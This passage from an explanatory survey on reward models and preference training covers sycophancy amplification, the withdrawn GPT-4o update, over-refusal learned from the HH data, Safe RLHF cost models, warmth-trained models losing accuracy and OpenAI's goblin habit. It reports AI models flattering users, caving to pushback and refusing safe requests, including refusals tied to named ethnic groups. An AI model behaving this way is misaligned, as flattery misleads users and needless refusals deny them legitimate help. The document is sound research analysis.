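Even with the excellent corrections included, the average correction scores only 0.3, so the mean-gap condition predicts more agreement. This prediction holds at β = 2, but stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, and agreement falls. Conversely, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers can raise agreement even when corrections score better on average. A developer who plans to optimize heavily therefore needs to check the top of the reward distribution as well as the averages.

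Shapira and colleagues also observe that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, but a small β can remove this protection. If the starting model agrees 1% of the time and agreeing answers score 1 point higher, agreement rises to 3% at β = 1 and to more than 99% at β = 0.1.

### How annotators create the reward for agreement

Optimization can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains it. Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers. For example,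 if annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still receive a lower average reward, because a few answers that almost always lose can pull the average log-odds below zero. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

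Annotators might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this, but it is a concrete reason to care about Lambert's question of who should label answers.

The researchers first generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of several thousand prompts containing a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and decreased on the others, as expected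 from the theory. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. The researchers' instructions asked for support in one kind of answer and factual accuracy in the other, and they did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models could have been responding to an encouraging tone. The models were also fairly small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so newer ones may behave differently.

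### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

The theory leads to a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim:

λ = β × ln(average w of agreeing answers / average w of corrections),

or zero if this is negative. In the muscle example with all corrections scoring 0, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and keeps agreement at 20%. With the excellent corrections included and β = 1, λ is zero because training already reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Calculating λ for every prompt would be expensive, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts.

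They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Knowing when to apply the penalty is difficult in practice, because the developer must identify both the prompts that contain a false claim and the answers that endorse it, and a policy may learn to exploit errors in either judgment. Applying the penalty to every prompt would discourage agreement with users who are right. The guarantee is also modest, since any sycophancy in the starting model remains.

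### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows how approval from users can become a training problem. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

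Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The thumbs-up labels may have accurately recorded what users liked, but they were poor labels for correctness or good advice. They also came from the people who had written the prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. OpenAI then combined the rewards in a way that gave this approval more influence over the policy. By the company's account, then, both the labels and the reward design were at fault. Outsiders cannot test that explanation without OpenAI's models and data.

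*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations before release missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after positive results from A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Those tests could not independently check the reward, because both relied on users' immediate reactions.

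### Agreement learned from neutral data

Agreement can increase without biased labels. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. About half of the model's preference data consists of the pairs Lambert described, which compare responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

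The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model answered correctly at first. They then pushed back in eleven ways, from asking "Are you sure?" to telling the model that it was wrong and must correct itself. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

The researchers found no obvious reason for this in the preference data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and they found none in which the assistant wrongly gave in to a user. They also tested Shapira and colleagues' explanation by having a language model rate how much each answer agreed with the user. About 6% of both chosen and rejected answers showed agreement. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a premise, that answer was the chosen one 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

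Blank and colleagues attribute the increase to the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(probability of the answer under the chosen model ÷ its probability under the rejected model).

This reward favors anything the chosen model does relatively more often, including behavior that never appears in the training pairs. In the pushback test, Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 0.6% of the time. Both rates of sycophancy are low, but the ratio between them is large.

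To test the explanation, the researchers generated new answers with various pairs of models and trained 15 more policies. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained policies gave in. When Qwen3 32B supplied the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the policy gave in more than a third of the time, far more often than Qwen3 32B itself. Reversing the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%.

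Training the policy only to imitate the chosen answers produced a rate of 21%. Six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers produced rates of 32% to 45%, as high as DPO or higher. The contrast therefore seems to exaggerate a difference that imitation would copy more faithfully. The larger model's answers usually were better, so the annotators were not at fault. The problem arose because the label also identified the writer, and the training objective rewarded every difference between writers.

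The researchers scored each training pair by comparing its internal activations with the change produced by DPO. Filtering out the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although filtering out 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior in earlier work. The signal behind sycophancy was spread thinly across the data. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models raised the sycophancy rate only to 14%, while 75,000 pairs raised it to 31%.

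Drawing both kinds of answer from many models worked better. When GPT-4.1 selected the pairs from 23 models' answers, the rate after DPO was 21%. Tülu 3, another open model, was also originally trained on answers from a varied pool, and the model's rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. Retraining it on answers from the two Qwen models raised the rate to 27%.

These results show that annotator bias is only one possible source of the reward. They are consistent with the covariance theorem, which applies to any reward regardless of its source.

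The size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so the increase appears only with vaguer pushback. Several of the challenges also told the model to correct its answer, so some of what it learned may have been obedience, which is useful in other settings.

### When confidence and agreement are informative

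Confidence is a legitimate sign of quality when it rises and falls with the chance of being correct. A doctor's "certainly" is useful if that doctor says "possibly" in less clear cases. Current models do not meet this standard well. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) compared the wording of models' explanations with their internal certainty when judging political claims. It found that how assertive the explanations sounded to human readers was only weakly related to that certainty.

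Some reward models tend to prefer higher confidence when an answer is correct. Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured whether the level a reward model preferred correlated with correctness. For Skywork-Llama-8B the correlation was 0.35, and removing the confidence-related directions from its activations reduced it to 0.13. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing them raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The correction removed useful information from the Llama model and a bias from the Qwen model, so a developer needs to measure calibration before deciding how strongly to apply it.

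Agreement with a user is evidence of correctness because users are often right. If 80% of users' claims are correct, a reward model that cannot check those claims will do well by favoring agreement. Favoring agreement fails under distribution shift, for example when a developer deploys the model on a topic where misconceptions are common.

Reward models can favor a user's wrong suggestion even on questions they otherwise rank correctly. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model ranked correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The models favored wrong suggestions 24% to 63% of the time and correct ones 60% to nearly 100% of the time. The AllenAI model favored almost every correct suggestion but also 58% of the wrong ones, while Skywork-Qwen-8B favored 96% of the correct suggestions and only 24% of the wrong ones. A reward model can therefore favor most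 correct suggestions while favoring far fewer wrong ones.

The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions while preserving agreement with correct ones using the simple correction that had worked for hedging. When they removed an agreement-related direction from the activations, the model agreed less with wrong suggestions, but it also agreed less with correct ones or showed other losses. Whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right, and a correction that acts on agreement alone does not take that into account.

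## Harmlessness, refusal and helpfulness

Refusing a request, like agreeing with a user, is right on some prompts and wrong on others. A model should decline to plan a bank robbery but answer a question about how banks prevent one. When annotators judge dangerous and ordinary requests in separate tasks, a reward model trained on their preferences may learn that refusing is harmless and complying is helpful, whatever the request. This problem is well documented in the HH data, which developers have used to train more than 200 models.

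### Two tasks for annotators

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help or advice and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful answer, and training treated the other answer as the preferred one. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The helpfulness task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the red-teaming task about 44,000.

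No one was asked to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in either task. On an ordinary request, a refusal is usually the less helpful answer. On a red-team prompt, almost any answer that doesn't help the user counts as less harmful, including "I can't answer that".

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. They take this as evidence that the two goals partly conflict, but the result probably combines two different problems. The goals do conflict when a model trained only on helpfulness gives higher scores to full answers to dangerous requests. But when a model trained only on harmlessness gives higher scores to unhelpful answers to ordinary requests, there is usually no danger to avoid, and the model is misapplying a pattern from the red-team data.

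Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved the problem for reward models, especially large ones. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest. They suggest that a reward model trained on the mixture may first classify the prompt and then score the answer accordingly.

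A reward model could easily learn to identify danger by topic from these data, because the red-team and helpfulness prompts differ so much. Researchers measured how far a model's internal activations on each prompt lay from those on typical helpfulness prompts. A random red-team prompt was farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the measure used no red-team examples. But a reward model that identifies danger by topic will misjudge safe questions about dangerous subjects.

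Early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues believe they had optimized harmlessness too far and helpfulness too little, since a stock refusal is much easier to learn than a good answer. Each red-team conversation also continued from the more harmful answer, so the later turns contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Using more helpfulness prompts in policy training partly fixed the problem.

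### Real conflict and conflict from the instructions

A model cannot both fully answer a dangerous request and refuse it, and better data will not change that. But it can refuse and still be helpful, for instance by explaining its objection. How much of the measured conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was unavoidable therefore depends on whether annotators distinguished helpful refusals from unhelpful ones.

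A follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), concludes that crowdworkers in the earlier work had rewarded evasiveness. For new evaluations, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two similarly harmless answers. The gap in harmlessness ratings between models trained only for helpfulness and models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than before. At least some of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the instructions. However, the researchers also hired crowdworkers from a different company, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

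The researchers then replaced all the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. First, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers to red-team prompts according to written principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. A language model then compared pairs of the new model's answers using similar principles. These comparisons served as the harmlessness labels for a reward model, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. The resulting policy was almost never evasive and was less harmful than the earlier policies at the same level of helpfulness.

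With too much training, this correction also made the policy overly harsh toward users or led it to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most red-team replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading examples.

### Refusing safe requests

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that annotators had preferred as harmless in HH. The model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. The preference data therefore contain many examples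 in which annotators chose a useless answer over a toxic one, but few examples of a good refusal.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal does not strongly distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones in HH as a whole, although toxic answers were more likely to be rejected. Refusal could still be a shortcut, because refusals could be chosen more often on red-team prompts and rejected more often on ordinary ones, and the two effects would cancel out in the pooled data.

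To see what models learn from HH, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on it with DPO. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from HH. They tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them, such as harmless questions containing alarming words. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused at most 1.4% of either kind.

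| Model | Safe prompts refused, all HH data | Unsafe prompts refused, all HH data | Safe prompts refused, identity terms removed | Unsafe prompts refused, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 44.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 62.5% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Some of these refusals were apologies for not understanding rather than safety decisions, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Such apologies became common after training on the full data, which is consistent with the large share of failed answers among those that annotators had preferred.

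The last two columns report a test of whether models had learned to associate danger with particular groups of people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in HH's red-team prompts, while "old" and "young" appear more often in its helpfulness prompts. The researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms. Refusals of safe prompts then fell by 31% in GPT-2 and 18% in OPT, a larger proportional drop than for unsafe prompts, but rose slightly in Pythia.

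A second test used safe prompts that differed only in the group they named. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of the prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 20% of those containing "older" and 30% of those containing "young". A real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness could not explain this difference, because none of the requests was harmful.

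These rates show what HH can teach a small model, but they are not estimates for current assistants. *Constitutional AI* is evidence that different labels can nearly eliminate evasive replies to red-team prompts, but it did not measure refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest. More recent experiments on reward models indicate that the underlying confusion can persist, although some newer models judge harmful content very well.

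### What reward models learn from safety data

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured how training on HH changes a reward model. They compared two versions of a small model from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on other preference data and one trained on the same data plus HH. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every conversation for 19 attributes. Two were intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the researchers call "spoiler features", included refusal, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the equation

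reward = a constant for the pair + the sum of β × attribute,

where each attribute is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each β estimates how many points the attribute adds when the other labeled attributes stay the same.

Training on HH raised the β for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model therefore learned much of what the developers intended, but it learned to reward refusal in addition to harmlessness, as a model relying on a shortcut would.

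The reward model agreed with the annotators on 57% of pairs before training on HH and 74% afterwards. The remaining 26% include 8% of all pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly. The annotators may be partly responsible for these disagreements. GPT-4 rated 73% of pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Among the rest, its ratings matched the annotators' on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Either the annotators' labels on those pairs are unreliable, or GPT-4 and the reward model share a bias.

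Revel and colleagues also had a language model change the tone of some answers while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell by 3 points. Among the attributes they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would misrank a pair it had previously ranked correctly rose by 13%.

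Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a method called REFORM to search for larger errors in reward models trained on HH and on the safety dataset introduced in *BeaverTails* (2023). REFORM looks for good answers that score badly by using a policy trained on the preferred behavior. At each step, the policy proposes five likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses among them by balancing low reward against fluency. To look for bad answers that score well, REFORM reverses the search and uses a policy trained on flipped labels.

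In one case the search found, a user requested a prank involving someone's shampoo. The reward model gave 3.2 to a suggestion of glitter and 0.7 to one that used crushed vitamins and included a warning that they might cause an allergic reaction. A long, clumsy refusal scored −3.6. On a request about stealing personal data, a harmful answer full of misspellings scored 6.0, while two correctly spelled harmful answers scored 3.4 and 2.8. The answers differ in content as well as form, so they are not clean counterfactual pairs, but the reward model clearly was not ranking them by safety.

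REFORM adds such failures to the training data. It creates variants of the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, keeps those that reverse the ranking, and retrains the model with the correct labels. The table shows how this changed four scores.

| Answer | Original score | Score after REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" | −19.6 | 6.1 |
| Ethical advice to a regulator whom companies offer favors | −11.2 | 9.0 |
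| Warning that manipulating public records is illegal | −11.8 | 5.7 |
| Instructions for robbing a gas station | −13.4 | −4.8 |

The first three answers are acceptable, but the original model scored them about as badly as the robbery instructions. This looks like over-refusal in the reward model, which penalizes safe answers on sensitive topics. Comparisons between prompts need some caution, because Bradley-Terry training only determines score differences between answers to the same prompt.

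Pathmanathan and Huang report that the retrained models were usually more robust to answers with padding, misspellings or repeated harmful words, but slightly less robust to answers with those words capitalized. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Because the method searches for failures, its examples show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

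A more recent reward model did much better on harmful content. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice, with answers similar in length and hedging. The model preferred the sound advice in every pair. The test does not measure over-refusal, because both answers gave advice.

Further training on politeness, an apparently unrelated attribute, weakened the model's ability to score sound advice above harmful advice. The researchers trained it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the more polite one was labeled as chosen. The model then preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. The average score difference between sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3.

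### A reward model and a cost model

Each HH comparison has a label for either helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead trains a reward model on helpfulness labels and a separate cost model on harm labels. The later discussion of rating each attribute separately covers models with many such scores.

The cost model needs more than comparisons, which show which answer is more harmful but not what level of cost is acceptable. Annotators therefore also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss for a pair as

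−ln σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − ln σ(s₁c₁) − ln σ(s₂c₂),

where c is an answer's cost and s is 1 if the answer is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The first term ranks the two answers. The others push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

Policy training then maximizes the average helpfulness reward r, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective, leaving out the KL penalty, as the average of

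r − λ(c − d).

The multiplier λ sets how much helpfulness the policy should give up to reduce cost by one point. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that process images as well as text, gives the second update as

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × J,

where α is a step size and J is the amount by which the policy's recent average cost exceeds the limit. If answers are too harmful, λ rises and harm counts for more. If they are well within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Developers therefore choose a limit on harm instead of guessing the right weight in advance.

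Suppose the cost limit is zero, and a full answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. The full answer scores 4 − 3λ and the refusal scores 2λ, so the refusal scores higher once λ exceeds 0.8. Helpfulness and harmlessness really do conflict here, and λ makes the tradeoff between them explicit. For a safe question, both the answer and the refusal should have a cost of −2. If the rewards are still 4 and 0, the answer scores 4 points higher at any λ, so the objective does not favor refusal.

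BeaverTails provides some evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness can be scored separately, since its helpfulness reward did not correlate significantly with whether annotators had marked an answer safe. After Safe RLHF training, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to red-team prompts also received lower harm scores, although this result relies on a cost model to measure harm.

Even with separate labels, each model can learn its own spurious attributes. The helpfulness labels can favor length or confidence, and the cost model can learn to treat sensitive topics as dangerous. If the cost model gives the answer to the safe question a cost of 3 instead of −2, the refusal again scores higher once λ exceeds 0.8. A stricter limit will tend to make this kind of over-refusal worse.

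The limit also applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the policy meets a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this weakness. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both give developers more control over rare, severe harms, but they still depend on the cost model to identify harmful answers.

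## Warm and playful personalities

Developers often train assistants to have a personality, such as that of a caring friend or a playful expert. A personality affects almost every answer, so anything a model learns along with it can spread widely. In one study, models trained to sound warmer also made more factual errors. At OpenAI, a reward for playfulness led ChatGPT to mention goblins more and more often.

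### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly and tested whether they became less accurate. *Nature* published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April 2026. The main results barely changed, but the revision added GPT-4o to two of the control experiments.

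The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with no preference labels or reward model. The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers. They told GPT-4o to keep all the facts but write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance and informal language. They then trained the five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers. Human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

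The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and similar disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. When a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, one warm model replied that it was "so glad" the user had asked and that many products "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

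Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, or about 60% relative to the original rates. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflect the worst combinations of model, task and prompt.

Some of those prompts included a personal remark. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

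The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was 6.8 points for questions with no false belief or emotion, 11 points for those with a false belief, and 12.1 points for those with both. Extra agreement with the user therefore seems to account for about 4 of the 11 points, and the rest is the general loss of accuracy.

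Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **General damage.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
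- **Fine-tuning itself.** Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models.
- **The training method.** The researchers also asked three original models to be warm through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Errors often rose, though less than after fine-tuning and less consistently.

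The comparison with cold models is the strongest evidence that the style of the answers mattered. But it doesn't isolate warmth, because the warm and cold answers differ in more than warmth. GPT-4o was instructed to validate users' feelings in the warm answers, and to remove such validation and be concise in the cold ones. A model that learns to validate users' feelings may also start to validate their beliefs.

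Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and inaccuracy might be linked, though they tested neither. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so models may have learned the link from human writing. Alternatively, annotators may have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier preference training, just as they may reward agreement. Fine-tuning could then have amplified a correlation the models had already learned.

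### Warmth or the conversations

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from the conversations used for training. The original study did not train any models on the same conversations with ChatGPT's answers unchanged. Shi and colleagues added this control, using a rebuilt ShareGPT dataset about ten times as large.

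The researchers trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each of three versions of the data. One version kept the original answers, and another made every answer warm. The third matched the tone to the request, with direct answers to factual questions, firm corrections of mistakes, professional answers on medical and safety topics, and warm answers to people seeking support.

They also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, many of them from the tests' own training sets. GPT-4o wrote one version with uniformly warm answers and another with matched tones. The table shows the average change in score across the three models, in percentage points.

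| Test | ShareGPT, original answers | ShareGPT, all warm | ShareGPT, matched tone | Test-like data, all warm | Test-like data, matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −13 | −8 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Common misconceptions | −7 | −6 | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| Trivia | −7 | −7 | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| Medical questions | −5 | −5 | −4 | 0 | −3 |
| Honesty under pressure | −3 | +5 | +20 | −15 | +2 |

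On the first four tests, training on the original answers reduced accuracy at least about as much as training on warm ones, so warm rewriting was not necessary for the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, because ShareGPT contains long conversations while most of the tests consist of single questions.

Matching the tone to the request helped a little on three of those tests, but changing the training data helped much more. When the training questions resembled those in the tests, even uniformly warm answers lowered scores by at most 2 points. This is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because training on similar questions could have hidden its effect, and the dataset had no neutral-tone version for comparison.

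The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says elsewhere. Its ShareGPT averages are hard to interpret because one model's score rose by more than 30 points in every version. The pattern is clearer on the test-like data, where uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models by 9 to 23 points, while matched tones raised it slightly on average. This supports the original concern about warmth more than the paper's title suggests.

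The loss of accuracy from training on unaltered answers also seems to conflict with the earlier result for cold models, which were trained on ShareGPT conversations without becoming consistently less accurate. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues trained more heavily, with about five times as many conversations in total and twice the learning rate used for the original study's open models. Another is that GPT-4o had rewritten the cold answers, while the unaltered ones came from an older ChatGPT. The two studies could both be right if heavy training on these conversations reduces accuracy whatever the tone, while lighter training does so mainly when the answers are warm.

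The reply leaves the original finding on false beliefs largely untested. Its sycophancy test used multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and research, with no factual errors to correct. The models chose the user's view 94% to 96% of the time before fine-tuning, so the test had little room to detect an increase.

Shi and colleagues' experiments with system prompts are also evidence that warmth can have its own effect, since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the warm prompt from the original study. The effect depended on the task. Compared with a plain prompt, the warm prompt lowered accuracy from 74% to 58% on common misconceptions and from 55% to 43% on medical questions. But it raised accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped the model organize its reasoning.

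A preliminary experiment that comes closer to preference training used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward based mainly on another model's ratings of empathy. The trained model's empathy score rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while its scores on trivia and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The experiment was a single run and did not test another reward for comparison, so the declines may not be specific to empathy.

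### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI noticed a side effect first and then had to find the trait behind it, whereas the warmth studies started with a trait and looked for side effects. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors. The company was not especially alarmed until the numbers rose again with GPT-5.4.

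Many of the goblin mentions came from responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

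The prompt never mentioned goblins, so OpenAI looked for a cause in training. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favor the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't indicate how large the advantage was.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Replacing only the creature in each metaphor would have tested this more directly. Either way, policy training on this reward would make goblins more common.

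### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. Yet as creature mentions increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The model uses the same weights whatever the prompt, so a change learned under one prompt can affect its answers under others.

Reused training data can then reinforce the habit. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common, more of those examples mention goblins. The next model imitates them, so it also mentions goblins more often, and its answers may become examples for another round. By then, the habit no longer depends on the original reward.

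OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company's account shows that the data could have fed a feedback loop, but it doesn't measure how much of the increase came from reused data and how much from direct transfer between prompts.

Controlled experiments show that direct transfer varies greatly. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on answers that all mentioned goblins, with a different system prompt for each version. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers with that prompt and 39% with other prompts, a gap of 17 points. After training under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the gap was 62 points, so the habit was mostly limited to the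 training prompt.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues attribute this to how close a prompt is to the model's default behavior. Training under a generic prompt changes the default, which affects answers everywhere, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes behavior under that prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the further a prompt was from the default before training, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 across 15 prompts and four behaviors.

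These results are compatible with OpenAI's, even though the Nerdy habit spread to other answers at OpenAI and mostly stayed within the Nerdy personality in the experiment. OpenAI reported that the habit grew proportionally in Nerdy and other answers. If mentions of goblins rise from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of others, both rates have risen tenfold, but the gap between them has widened. The experiment also used imitation instead of a reward, and much smaller models.

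### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favored such mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it had still learned the habit and mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4.

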